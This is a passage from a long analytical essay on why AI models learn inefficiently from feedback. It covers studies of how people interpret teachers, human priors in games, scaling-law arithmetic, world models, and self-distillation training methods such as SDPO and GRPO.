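| Small neural network trained on recorded games | 25.3 | 35.0 |
| Pragmatic program | 38.2 | 42.8 |
| Human learners | – | 44.3 |

The two added assumptions raised the score by a quarter on identical messages. With live teachers, the assumptions closed most of the gap between the literal program and people. The remaining gap may overstate the human advantage, since the human learners also saw their scores after each round. With live teachers, the neural network did about as well as the literal program. Sumers and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to use most of the literal information but missed what the teachers implied.

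A further test compared the benefit of richer messages with the benefit of better interpretation. The programs received messages from many teachers, one kind of message at a time. The pragmatic program scored 50.4 with only evaluations and 58.2 with only descriptions, so the richer messages added about 8 points. The literal program scored 40.6 on the same descriptions, so better interpretation added nearly 18 points. These results come from one simple game and depend on assumptions written with that game in mind, but they still contradict the idea that rich feedback is enough by itself.

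In *Language and Experience* (2025), people learned unfamiliar video games with or without written advice from an earlier player. Advice cut the median number of attempts they needed from 4 to 2.25. It helped a purpose-built model, which combined the advice with its own experience, by a similar proportion, from 2.5 attempts to 1.25. A language model playing on its own did not learn significantly better with the advice, and solved the first level in only 3 of 10 games. This may be more because it struggled to play the games than because it misunderstood the advice. Wrong advice can also mislead learners who understand it. In one game, the advice wrongly warned that green blocks were dangerous, and the person and the purpose-built model that received it both avoided the blocks completely for three episodes.

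### How much feedback helps people

If feedback matters as much as the feedback-limited view implies, people should learn less when their feedback is worse. Research on education supports this. Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020), in *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, combined 994 results from 435 studies with about 61,000 participants. They measured effects by d, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores vary). The last column of the table converts d into a ranking, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

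| Kind of feedback | Results | Average effect (d) | Share of learners without feedback whom the average learner with it outscores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward or punishment | 39 | 0.24 | 59% |
| Corrective: right or wrong, usually with the right answer | 238 | 0.46 | 68% |
| High-information: the above, plus help with monitoring one's own learning | 42 | 0.99 | 84% |

The effect of high-information feedback is four times that of a bare reward. But the three figures come from different studies, with different pupils, tasks and teachers, so the kind of feedback may not account for all of the difference. Studies with a control group found smaller effects (0.42) than studies that compared the same pupils before and after (0.63). Dissertations also found smaller effects than journal articles, which suggests that disappointing results often go unpublished. Wisniewski and colleagues removed 35 extreme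 results, the largest of which came from research that used music as a reward and included an implausible d of 11.98. Removing them was reasonable, but it partly explains why the figure for rewards is low. Part of the benefit of high-information feedback may also come from teaching pupils how to manage their own attention or motivation, which has no obvious equivalent in language models.

Feedback can also do harm. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, a 1996 meta-analysis by Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi, covered 607 comparisons and 23,663 observations. Feedback raised performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average but lowered it in more than a third of the comparisons. Neither sampling error nor whether the feedback was positive or negative could explain this. Wisniewski and colleagues, looking only at education, found negative effects in 17% of cases.

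Kluger and DeNisi's *Feedback Interventions* (1998) attributes much of the harm from feedback to cues that shift people's attention from the task to themselves. Praise and destructive criticism both did less good than feedback without such cues. Feedback also helped less on complex or unfamiliar tasks, so the people who need it most tend to gain least from it. This explanation concerns motivation and performance, not learning, and a language model has no self-esteem to protect in the sense the theory requires. But if much of the feedback people get is useless or harmful, their skill at learning on the job can't come just from getting plenty of it.

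Unlike the educational studies, which vary the learner along with the feedback, *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* (Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi, 2026) kept the learner the same. It trained small language models on speech addressed to children, then used reinforcement learning with rewards that imitated four ways in which caregivers respond. Rewards for structural alignment, meaning how closely a caregiver's reply shares the structure of the child's sentence, improved the models' grammar most. Rewards based on signs of successful or failed communication helped moderately, while those based on emotional warmth or on replies related in meaning to what the child had said did not improve grammar. Because only the feedback changed, this result favours the feedback-limited view. It also shows that plentiful, sincere feedback can contain no information about the skill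 being learned.

### Whether language models draw the same inferences

Language models are trained on a vast number of conversations, so they should be much better than the 2020 programs at working out what a teacher means, but the evidence is mixed. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) reports that models trained to follow instructions understand implied meanings better than the raw models they came from, and that step-by-step reasoning and a few examples also help. *PragReST* (2026) reports slower progress in this area than in mathematics and programming, though the studies it cites for continuing weakness date from 2023 to 2025 and so tested older models. It attributes the weakness partly to a lack of training data, because labelling examples of implied meaning by hand is expensive. If that is right, models have trouble interpreting feedback partly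 because their training included little feedback on how they interpret what people say.

An assistant's choice of the right action is weak evidence that it understood a remark. In the "too long" case, the assistant should shorten the current draft under all three explanations, so only the next interview will show whether it understood why. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) investigates this gap between action and belief. Pretrained models often fail to infer a user's preferences from evidence, and training them on the correct answers helps only partly. A Bayesian form of training can make a model's choices match those of an ideal reasoner. But many different beliefs lead to the same choice, so a model that follows a correction correctly may still have formed the wrong belief and may misapply the correction later.

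The hardest part of interpreting many corrections is working out how widely they apply. Zhou and colleagues built a system for coding agents that turns each correction into a rule stating when it applies. They acknowledge that the system relies on interpreting the user correctly, and that ambiguous or context-dependent corrections remain difficult. Agents can also read too much into a correction. *When Contextual Inference Fails* examines whether agents can drop an inference about a partner's meaning once it proves wrong, as the assistant should when it learns that the editor was on holiday.

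When a developer reduces a comment to a single score for training, the model can lose the comment's meaning, even if it could have explained the comment in conversation. If "too long" becomes −1, for example, the model no longer has the information that length was the problem. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) argues that the score for a comment containing both praise and criticism can be close to arbitrary. But models trained on full comments may learn to follow criticism indiscriminately, even when it is wrong, according to *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

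### Which explanation can claim interpretation

Supporters of the feedback-limited view can point out that people write their remarks for other people. A remark that depends on the reader's knowledge of people is a poor signal for a reader who lacks that knowledge. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (2020) cites research in which people taught each other simple concepts by example almost as well as possible, and contrasts this with people's failure to teach simple reinforcement learners to follow a path.

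The learner-limited view is better supported, because when Sumers and colleagues replayed the same messages to a different reader, the score rose. But their result supports a different version of the view from the one Sutskever defended. The literal and pragmatic programs updated their estimates with the same equation, and the pragmatic one did better because it assumed more about how people talk. In the dog experiment, more powerful reward-maximisation made matters worse. In these cases, people have knowledge about teachers that a model could acquire without a better learning algorithm. The Gemini 2.5 Flash model that Google DeepMind trained on conversations with a teacher seems to have acquired some of it.

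Teachers can also state the rule behind a correction themselves. The editor could write "match the length to how much the guest had to say", which would leave the assistant little to infer. But the editor would then have to work out the rule, which they may never have put into words. They wrote "too long" because an experienced colleague would have understood it. Stating the rule may not be enough either, since Zhou and colleagues' coding agents often broke rules that they had in writing.

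## What the learner already knows

Knowing how teachers talk is a small part of what people bring to a job. Suppose two assistants work for the editor with 1,024 possible preferences (five decisions with four options each), and both try one combination at a time until the editor accepts a draft. The newcomer needs about 512 drafts, as before. The experienced assistant has worked for several similar editors and already knows four of the five decisions, which leaves four combinations and takes two or three drafts. Judged by the number of drafts, the experienced assistant appears to learn about 200 times faster, although both follow the same procedure.

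Comparisons between people and AI systems have the same weakness. People may need fewer examples because they have a better learning rule, or because they start out knowing more of the answer.

### A million times more text

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Patel argues that AI systems have improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data, and hardly at all because they learn more from each example. He estimates that a person who takes in about 2,000 words an hour will have encountered some 200 million tokens by adulthood, whereas leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. He calls this close to a million-fold difference. With these figures, the ratio is 50,000 at ten trillion tokens and 500,000 at a hundred trillion.

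Patel's other comparisons involve physical skills. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, but AI systems trained on millions of hours of recorded demonstrations still can't do complex, open-ended tasks with one. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times more data than the teenager to train their self-driving cars, even if all sixteen years of the teenager's life count as training.

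The 20 hours mean little on their own, because a teenager can already recognise a pedestrian, judge a distance and understand the instructor at the first lesson. Patel allows for this by counting the sixteen years, but the comparison is still uneven. The model that steers a car has to fit on the car's computer, and small models need more data than large ones to reach the same standard. Developers have also had little reason to use less data while they could easily collect more. To find out how much of the human advantage comes from prior knowledge, researchers have to vary that knowledge and hold the task constant.

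### Hiding what people know

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, did this with a simple platform game. The player must take a key to a door, climbing ladders and avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. The researchers told players only to finish as fast as possible using the arrow keys. They made versions that hid or contradicted what people would normally assume, while keeping the shortest route and the reward the same. A different group of 120 people played each version.

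| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects appear as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background patterns hide which surfaces a player can use | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects look misleading, such as ice cream in place of spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Patterned background, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
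| Decoy blocks surround the real objects | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Meanings, objects, surfaces and similarities all hidden | about 20 | 40 |

General assumptions helped players more than specific facts. Players coped fairly well without knowing which block was the key but struggled when they couldn't tell which parts of the screen were objects worth investigating. With all these cues hidden, they moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. The average of 20 minutes may understate the difficulty, because many people gave up and the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25 to keep others playing.

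Dubey and colleagues also trained a reinforcement learning program on a smaller game, to check whether the altered games were harder for any learner. Hiding meanings, objects or usable surfaces made no significant difference to the program. But it needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its type of neural network has a built-in assumption about visual similarity.

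In an earlier pair of games, people needed about 3,000 key presses to finish the version with familiar graphics and 6,500 to finish the same game with the meanings hidden, while the program needed about 4 million for each. Hiding the meanings therefore cut the human advantage from roughly 1,300-fold to 600-fold. The remaining advantage could come from a better learning rule or from knowledge the players still had, such as that things fall and that the left arrow moves a character left. When Dubey and colleagues also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys in the larger game, they found it extremely hard themselves, despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times.

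Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another game, 30 people saw a princess, assumed that she was the goal and walked straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random found rewards hidden elsewhere and collected almost four times as much as the people did.

### Building the knowledge into a program

In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) gave a program called EMPA some of the assumptions that people start with. They compared it with 300 people on 90 simple video games. The games showed every object as a plain coloured block to both people and programs, so an object's appearance did not reveal what it was for.

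EMPA assumes that a game contains a few kinds of object, that each kind moves in its own way, that events happen only when two objects touch, and that a game ends when the number of some object reaches zero. Even under these assumptions, ten kinds of object allow more than 3.6 × 10^37 possible games, or about 125 bits of uncertainty. EMPA starts by assigning them all equal probability, then updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule as it plays. It also seeks out and touches objects it has not yet tried, and it plans by simulating moves in the version of the game to which it assigns the highest probability.

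EMPA's learning efficiency was within a factor of ten of the human level on 79 of the 90 games, and it beat people on roughly two-thirds of the games. DDQN, a standard reinforcement learning program without these assumptions, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. People usually finished within 1,000 actions, a point at which programs like DDQN are still choosing actions at random.

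So a program with a familiar learning rule can come close to human speed if it starts with the right assumptions. But EMPA's assumptions fitted the games unusually well, because the games were written in the same description language that EMPA uses for its hypotheses. EMPA also received a list of objects and their positions, so it did not have to find them in an image. The assumptions were not enough by themselves, since EMPA failed many games completely when Tsividis and colleagues replaced its purposeful exploration with random actions or removed parts of its planning. They leave open whether their approach would work in environments that match its assumptions less closely.

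Both experiments weaken the inference from fast learning to a better learning rule, although missing knowledge still counts as a limit in the learner.

### Where prior knowledge comes from

Children have to learn that keys open doors, and they do so after seeing far less text than a language model sees. If people are unusually efficient at acquiring their prior knowledge, they might still have a better learning rule than language models. Patel considers three other explanations (evolution, the senses and brain size) and finds each insufficient.

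Patel doubts that evolution gave people the equivalent of a model's weights. He points out that the human genome takes up about 3 gigabytes and that only 1–2% of it codes for proteins, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. The genome is even smaller than he says, because 3.2 billion base pairs at two bits each take up 0.8 gigabytes. He thinks evolution is more likely to have found good settings and loss functions, as Marblestone suggested, and that people learn the equivalent of the weights during their lives.

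*Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) agrees that the genome is far too small to specify the brain's wiring, but describes how compact rules for growing a brain could still pass on useful biases. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) reports that researchers have built artificial versions, in which a small network generates the weights of a much larger one, which can then perform well without training. EMPA's assumptions would fit on a few pages, and they were worth a factor of a hundred or more on most games. The genome's size therefore rules out inheriting a large body of knowledge, but not a short list of assumptions.

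The senses provide much more data than language. Patel puts a childhood's sensory input at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, which would still leave a gap of at least a hundredfold. That estimate depends heavily on how much of what a child sees is new information. If the eyes send the brain about ten million bits a second, a twelve-year-old has received roughly 2 × 10^15 bits while awake, over ten times the information in 40 trillion tokens of text at three bits each. Most of this is repetition, since a wall looks much the same from one second to the next, and nobody knows how much to discount it.

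Patel's better argument is that people who are blind or deaf from an early age are as intelligent as anyone else, so extra sensory data can't be what makes people clever. This is good evidence that no single sense is essential, but weaker evidence that sensory experience as a whole matters little, because a blind child still handles objects, moves around and hears the results. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens, but signing is also language, and a child in a signing household may see a lot of it.

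Steve Byrnes prefers to compare a person learning to drive with a general learning algorithm that also has years of prior experience. The algorithm would spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, then get 30 hours of driving practice. Byrnes argues that no known algorithm would then drive as well as a person. If one could, he says, somebody would already have used it, since this would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

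Byrnes rejects the objections that such a model might be too big for a car's computer and that training it might cost more than any company would pay. His conclusion depends on an experiment that nobody has run at full scale, although researchers have given people and models the same experience in smaller tests. But he is right that appealing to prior knowledge does little to settle the question until someone shows that a machine can acquire that knowledge from a similar amount of experience.

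### How much a bigger model would help

The brain might also need less data because it is larger. It has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and Patel puts leading models at roughly 5 trillion weights. If one synapse does the work of one weight, the brain is 20 times larger. Larger models reach a given level of error with less data, and the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted to several hundred training runs in 2022, gives an estimate of how much less:

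L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the model's error in predicting text, N is its number of weights, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the error that would remain however large N and D became. The second term is the extra error from too small a model, and the third is the extra error from too little data. The published exponents are a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

Training cost is roughly proportional to N × D, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade size against data. At the best trade-off, a small move in either direction no longer reduces the error, which happens when

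a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The size term is then b/a = 0.82 times the data term, and together they add 1.82 times the data term to E. Now let the model become infinitely large. The size term disappears, and the data term can grow to 1.82 times its old value before the total error is back where it started. Because the data term falls only as D^0.28, this allows D to shrink by a factor of

(1 + b/a)^(1/b) = 1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

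Intermediate sizes follow from the same formula.

| Size compared with the compute-optimal model | Reduction in data for the same error |
|---|---|
| 10 times larger | 3.7 times |
| 20 times larger (the brain, by Patel's count) | 4.5 times |
| 100 times larger | 6.0 times |
| Infinitely large | 8.5 times |

Patel rounds the last figure to ten and concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve, since they are thousands to millions of times more efficient. If the formula holds, he is right that size alone cannot explain the gap.

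The exact constants have little effect on the result. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues found in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) that the published constants fit the original data badly, partly because of rounding. A later fit in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) gives exponents of 0.351 and 0.459, which reduce the limit from 8.5 to about 6. The amount of text the starting model was trained on, relative to its size, matters more. Developers often train a small model on far more text than is compute-optimal, because small models are cheaper to run. For a model trained on 100 times the optimal amount, the same calculation gives about a 140-fold saving, although most of this comes from not wasting data on a model too small to benefit from it.

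The calculation also assumes that model size and data contribute to the model's error separately. *Skaling* (2026) tests a formula in which they interact. When both formulas were fitted to a limited set of training runs, the interacting formula's prediction error on the furthest extrapolations was about a sixth of the Chinchilla formula's, though the two were nearly equal when fitted to a full set. The figure of 8.5 relies on extrapolating further still, to infinitely large models, so it is less certain than it may appear from its derivation.

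Above all, the formula describes one way of training. Its constants come from runs that aimed to use computing power efficiently, not to learn as much as possible from limited text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) investigates what happens when data is fixed and computing power is unlimited, starting from 200 million tokens, which is also Patel's figure for a human childhood. The paper matched the ordinary method's results with 5.17 times less data by repeating the data, penalising large weights more strongly, enlarging the model and combining several separately trained models. The writer Gwern's *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting* suggests that brains generalise well because they are enormous networks that learn from little data in very large steps, and proposes training artificial networks the same way. In reinforcement learning too, larger versions of the game-playing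 program in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) needed less data to reach a given score.

These results suggest that 8.5 may not be a limit on neural networks in general, but a fivefold improvement is still far smaller than the ratios in Patel's comparisons. Equal prediction error may also be the wrong standard for comparing people with models. Language models predict the next word better than people do, so people evidently don't need to match a model's error to have useful knowledge.

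### Learning from imagined experience

A learner can also get more from each real attempt by imagining others. After one correction, the editor's assistant might think of ten possible openings, picture the editor's reaction to each, and write only the most promising. An AI system can do something similar with a world model, a part of the program that learns to predict the result of each possible action.

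The program in *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) starts with no knowledge of Atari video games and uses a world model to learn each one from 100,000 actions, about two hours of play. Before each move, it runs 16 short simulations, compares the predicted results and picks the action that looks best. It then trains itself to choose such actions directly. It also repeatedly returns to old positions and runs new simulations from them with its latest world model, so it learns more from the same two hours of play as its predictions improve.

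On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, the program averaged 2.43 across 26 games, with a median of 1.29, and beat people on 15 of them. The human scores also came after about two hours of practice, according to the explainer *EfficientZero*. A few huge wins raise the program's average, such as Asterix, where it scored 61,810 points against 8,503 for people. In Private Eye, a detective game with rare rewards, it scored 100 against 69,571. People did better at most of the games that require long exploration, where knowing what a key or a clue is for greatly reduces the searching needed.

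The program's two hours of play involve far more imagined moves than real ones. It makes roughly one training update for each real action, and each update draws on 256 past positions. If it runs 16 simulations from each position, that makes about 400 million imagined moves, or 4,000 for every real one. Playing that many moves at the games' normal speed would take about eleven months of continuous play.

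Byrnes objects that imagined moves should count as experience. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned board games by playing itself tens of millions of times. If a later version needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and simulated the rest internally, Byrnes would find that interesting, but he would still consider the tens of millions important for understanding how it learns. He argues that it isn't obvious people can do the same, because someone replaying a memory has stopped attending to what is in front of them. Others suspect that the brain unconsciously rehearses experience much faster than it happened, but nobody knows how many imagined games a human player plays.

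The objection is strong against anyone who cites EfficientZero V2 as evidence that machines now learn the way people do, or as well as people do. It matters less for learning on the job, where real attempts are scarce and computing is comparatively cheap, and Byrnes accepts that these methods are useful there. The editor would be satisfied with an assistant that got the fourth draft right, even if it had imagined 4,000 versions of it first.

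The harder problem at work is making the imagined results accurate. Wang and colleagues show that errors in the world model carry over into the program's estimates of how good a position is, and for the first 40,000 training steps the program relies on recorded rewards instead. An office assistant would need to predict how an editor and their readers will react, which is much harder than predicting an Atari screen. Proposals to train deployed models on simulated work depend on similar predictions.

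Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, extended the approach to Minecraft, a game with a large three-dimensional world. Their program, Dreamer 4, learned entirely from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without playing the real game during training. It first learned to predict the video, then learned to imitate useful actions, and finally practised inside its own predictions. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of 1,000 hour-long test games and found a diamond, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, in 0.7%. An earlier program from OpenAI rarely got further than making sticks, although it had trained on about 100 times more data.

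Dreamer 4 is efficient only compared with other programs. Its recordings would take a person about five months to watch at 16 hours a day, and it trained on between 256 and 1,024 of Google's specialised AI chips. Experienced players find a diamond in about 20 minutes. But one of its results is relevant to Byrnes's thought experiment about driving. Hafner and colleagues trained a version of the world model on all the video, but included the players' actions for only 100 hours of it. This version predicted the effects of actions 85% as well as the full version by one measure of image quality, and equally well by another. It had learned most of what it knew about the game by watching, and needed relatively few examples to connect that knowledge to the controls. A teenager who has spent years as a passenger may learn to use the pedals and steering wheel in a similar way, though a whole childhood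 covers far more than one video game.

### Adding one more skill

Evolution and childhood may explain why a model needs trillions of tokens to reach the starting point of an educated adult. Patel's strongest argument is that, if so, a model that has reached that point should learn as efficiently as the adult does, and it doesn't. He argues that a trained model needs something like a hundred professors for each skill its developers want to add, while an educated person can learn another programming language without them.

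Patel's evidence comes from the companies that supply training data. Mercor and Surge advertise for specialists to convert old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to draft realistic securities filings, and consultants to write sample market research. By his account, each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write examples, explain their reasoning and draw up marking schemes. The model then practises much more than a student, who might do a textbook problem once or twice. A common form of reinforcement learning has the model attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times. The 13-number experiment by Morris and colleagues also relied on heavy practice, with 90,000 scored attempts.

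Job advertisements show how much data developers buy, which may be much more than their models need. Developers also want a skill to work reliably for millions of users with different documents and habits, whereas a new employee has to satisfy one office. *Pre-training under infinite compute* suggests that even existing methods could use less data. Its techniques added mathematical ability to an already trained model with 17.5 times less data than ordinary further training needed. Models can also pick up an unfamiliar notation or a project's conventions from a few examples in their context, so they already have at least some of the prior knowledge they need for fast learning, though they can't yet make what they learn permanent as efficiently.

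Patel's argument therefore supports the learner-limited view better than his comparisons of whole lifetimes do, because it starts after most of the prior knowledge is in place. But he doesn't measure how many examples a person and a model each need to learn the same new skill to the same standard. Developers can accept inefficient learning when they teach a model to format documents, because they pay for the training once and use the result in billions of sessions. The editor's preference about opening sentences is useful only to the editor, who is also the only person teaching it and has made just three corrections so far.

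## Turning feedback into a lasting change in the model

Three corrections can change a model permanently only if training uses them to update its weights. Training makes some tokens more likely and others less likely, so it needs a rule for choosing which. For example, a rejected summary might be 500 tokens long, of which only the first 30 were bad.

### One score for every token

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a standard RLVR method, doesn't look for the bad choice. The model makes several attempts at the same task and each attempt gets a score. Every token in an attempt then receives the same credit:

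credit = the attempt's score − the average score of the group

Suppose the assistant writes four drafts and the editor accepts one, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Subtracting the average score of 0.25 gives every token in the accepted draft a credit of 0.75 and every token in the other three a credit of −0.25. Training therefore discourages the rejected drafts' accurate quotations as strongly as their slow openings.

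If all four drafts fail, each score equals the average, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing. The same happens if all four succeed. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that N attempts all score alike is

p^N + (1 − p)^N

If a model solves a task one time in a hundred, a group of eight attempts will all fail 92% of the time. GRPO scores each attempt relative to the others in its group, so when all eight fail and get the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. GRPO therefore wastes most of the model's attempts at tasks this hard, even if each failure comes with a detailed error message.

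### Rereading the attempt with the feedback in view

In January 2026, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, proposed a way to use those messages. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), relies on the fact that a model can often see what was wrong with its answer once somebody tells it. The model first attempts the task as usual. The training software then adds the feedback to the prompt and has the same model reread its attempt, to find out how likely it would have been to write each token if it had known. The credit for the token at position t is

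A_t = log [ π(y_t | x, f, y_<t) / π(y_t | x, y_<t) ]

Here π is the probability the model gives token y_t, x is the task, f is the feedback, and y_<t are the tokens before y_t. Credit is negative for tokens that the feedback makes less likely and zero for tokens whose probability it doesn't change.

In the researchers' example, a user asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model answers with range(1, n + 1), which includes n because Python stops just before the second number. The feedback is "Don't include n." The model then rereads its answer with this feedback, without needing a corrected function. Most of the answer remains as likely as before, but the part that sets the end of the range becomes less likely. If, hypothetically, the probability of "+ 1" fell from 90% to 9%, its credit would be log(0.09/0.9), or about −2.3.

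Training then moves the model's probabilities without the feedback (the "student") towards its probabilities with the feedback (the "teacher"). This is called self-distillation because the same model is both student and teacher. It takes little extra time because a model can process an existing text much faster than it can generate one. The full version also compares probabilities for the 100 most likely alternatives at each position, so the student learns what to write instead as well as what to avoid.

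The method faces the self-verification problem that Greenblatt described, because the model trains on its own judgement and the training changes that judgement. Hübotter and colleagues tested teachers that changed at different rates. When the teacher changed with every update to the student, training eventually broke down, and accuracy on a set of programming problems never rose above 36.1%. A teacher frozen at its starting point gave 48.8%, and teachers that changed slowly gave about 50%. With a slowly changing teacher, the student ended up better than the original teacher. So a model can learn from its own judgement for at least a while, provided the judgement changes slowly.

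### Separating the algorithm from the feedback

In the first comparison with GRPO, on science questions and tool use, both methods received only a score for each attempt. SDPO used the scores to pick out a successful attempt and showed it to the teacher as feedback on the failed ones. Its average accuracy was 70.2%, against 66.6% for GRPO. Since only the algorithm differed, the gain seems to support the learner-limited view, but nearly all of it came from chemistry, where one model reached 80.0% with SDPO and 57.5% with the better of two versions of GRPO. Averaged over physics, biology, materials science and tool use, the two methods were within about half a point of each other.

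The second comparison used 131 programming problems, and SDPO also received error messages and failed tests. It reached 48.8% against GRPO's 41.2%, and needed a quarter as many attempts to match GRPO's final level. The model practised on the same problems it was later tested on, with half of the tests held back, so the result concerns improvement at particular tasks, which is weaker evidence of general skill but more relevant to learning a job.

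Because both the algorithm and the feedback changed, the 7.6 points need dividing up. Hübotter and colleagues also varied what the teacher saw:

| What the teacher saw besides the task | Student's accuracy after 60 training steps |
|---|---|
| Error messages and failed tests | 39.9% |
| A correct solution from another of the model's own attempts | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, and the attempt under review | 44.5% |

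The second row requires only scores, because the model itself produces the solution. The error messages therefore added 5.7 points with the same algorithm. GRPO reached 41.2% after 80 steps, only 1.4 points below the second row, which suggests that most of the gain on programming came from the richer signal. The last row shows that more information can also hurt performance. A teacher that saw the original attempt tended to stick to it, and the student explored less.

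GRPO couldn't have used the error messages, however, so the richer signal was useful only with a method that could learn from it. In a further test, the researchers averaged SDPO's credits into a single number for each attempt, which removed the information about where the mistake was. This version still beat GRPO but did worse than full SDPO. Feedback in words therefore helped by improving the overall score for each attempt, and working out which tokens were at fault helped further.

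The benefit also depended on how well the model could interpret feedback. All the models received the same kind of error messages, but SDPO helped the larger Qwen3 models much more than the smallest one, and it did worse than GRPO on an older model with 1.5 billion weights.

### Other ways to train on comments

Later work makes SDPO's advantage look smaller. Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*, ran the same model on the same programming benchmark and got 45.6% with GRPO and 47.3% with SDPO. The gap was 1.7 points instead of 7.6, mainly because GRPO did better. They also argued that SDPO wastes feedback because it never trains the teacher to interpret it. Their method first trains the teacher, with the feedback in view, to give higher probabilities to successful attempts than to failed ones. It then trains the student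 to match the improved teacher, and then repeats both steps. This raised accuracy to 49.6% but made the run 30–55% longer.

On difficult mathematics, SDPO's training collapsed, and GRPO beat both self-distillation methods. The same was true of pretrained models that had not yet learned to follow instructions. Li and colleagues suspect that such models can't understand the feedback, and that in mathematics a slightly wrong comment steers the student away from correct reasoning it might have found by itself. A score alone contains little information, but it doesn't mislead the student about which step was wrong.

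Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, most clearly separate the feedback from the model's ability to learn from it. A small model attempted a task, received a written critique from a much larger model, and tried again. At test time, it had one attempt and no critique. One method trains the model to give its revised answer on the first attempt. The other adds practice at predicting the critique, on the theory that a model that can predict a criticism has learned something about avoiding it.

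One task was a logic puzzle in which every character either always lies or always tells the truth. The untrained model solved 6% of these puzzles. GRPO with scores alone raised this to 37%. Ordinary reinforcement learning over both attempts, with the critiques, gave 35%, because the model learned to use critiques but not to do without them. Training on revised answers gave 80%, and predicting critiques gave 88%. The gains were much smaller in mathematics, where accuracy on one benchmark rose from 53% with GRPO to 55% with training on revised answers and 57% with predicting critiques.

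The researchers then replaced each critique with a sentence saying only whether the answer was right. This made training on revised answers much less effective. It made little difference to ordinary reinforcement learning's first-attempt accuracy on the puzzles, because that method hadn't been retaining what the critiques said. On this task, the model needed both the more informative feedback and the better training method. The critic was almost 30 times larger than the student, so some of the improvement may have come from the critic's superior knowledge of the answers, which an ordinary user's comments might not contain.

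### Learning from a user's replies

Users rarely write critiques, but their next message may contain a complaint. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) applies SDPO to conversations by using that next message as the feedback. In one example, a user wants a yes or no answer to whether water is wet. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user answers, "I said YES or NO only." The model then re-evaluates its reply with the complaint in its context and assigns the blame to the unnecessary words. If the user had moved on to an unrelated question, such as a multiplication problem, the credits would have been close to zero and the model would hardly have changed.

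This experiment is closer than the others to the case of the editor. One simulated user liked summaries that were concise, casual and suitable for beginners, and responded to each answer accordingly. After 50 exchanges, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's more than 85% of the time, and after 200 exchanges, more than 95% of the time. The trained model did at least as well as one that had a full description of the user's tastes in its context. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 exchanges, the trained model soon adapted.

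Fifty exchanges are still many more than three corrections. The simulated user was also unusually helpful, since it replied every time and had tastes simple enough to describe in a few adjectives. The same model played the user and judged the answers, so it may have rewarded a narrower idea of "casual" than a person would. Real conversations produced smaller gains. Training on about 50,000 replies from real users raised one model's score on a helpfulness test from 49.3 to 51.9.

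A single reply can also be a poor guide to what the user generally wants. Hwang, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization*, had the model write down guesses about a user, rate its confidence in each from 1 to 5, and revise them as it received more evidence. The student and teacher then both received the guesses during training. For the editor, the model might write "wants the most surprising claim first" with a confidence of 4, and "dislikes biography" with a confidence of 2.

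In a flight-booking task, the model predicted which flight a user would choose. With the largest model tested, accuracy was 41.7% before training, 46.8% with the written guesses in context, 74.4% after self-distillation on the raw conversations, and 76.0% after self-distillation with the guesses. The guesses helped a little, but training helped far more. But the training used the choices of 624 users, so the model may mainly have learned how to infer anyone's taste in flights, which is different from learning one person's preferences from that person's corrections.

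### Why a lesson ends with the session

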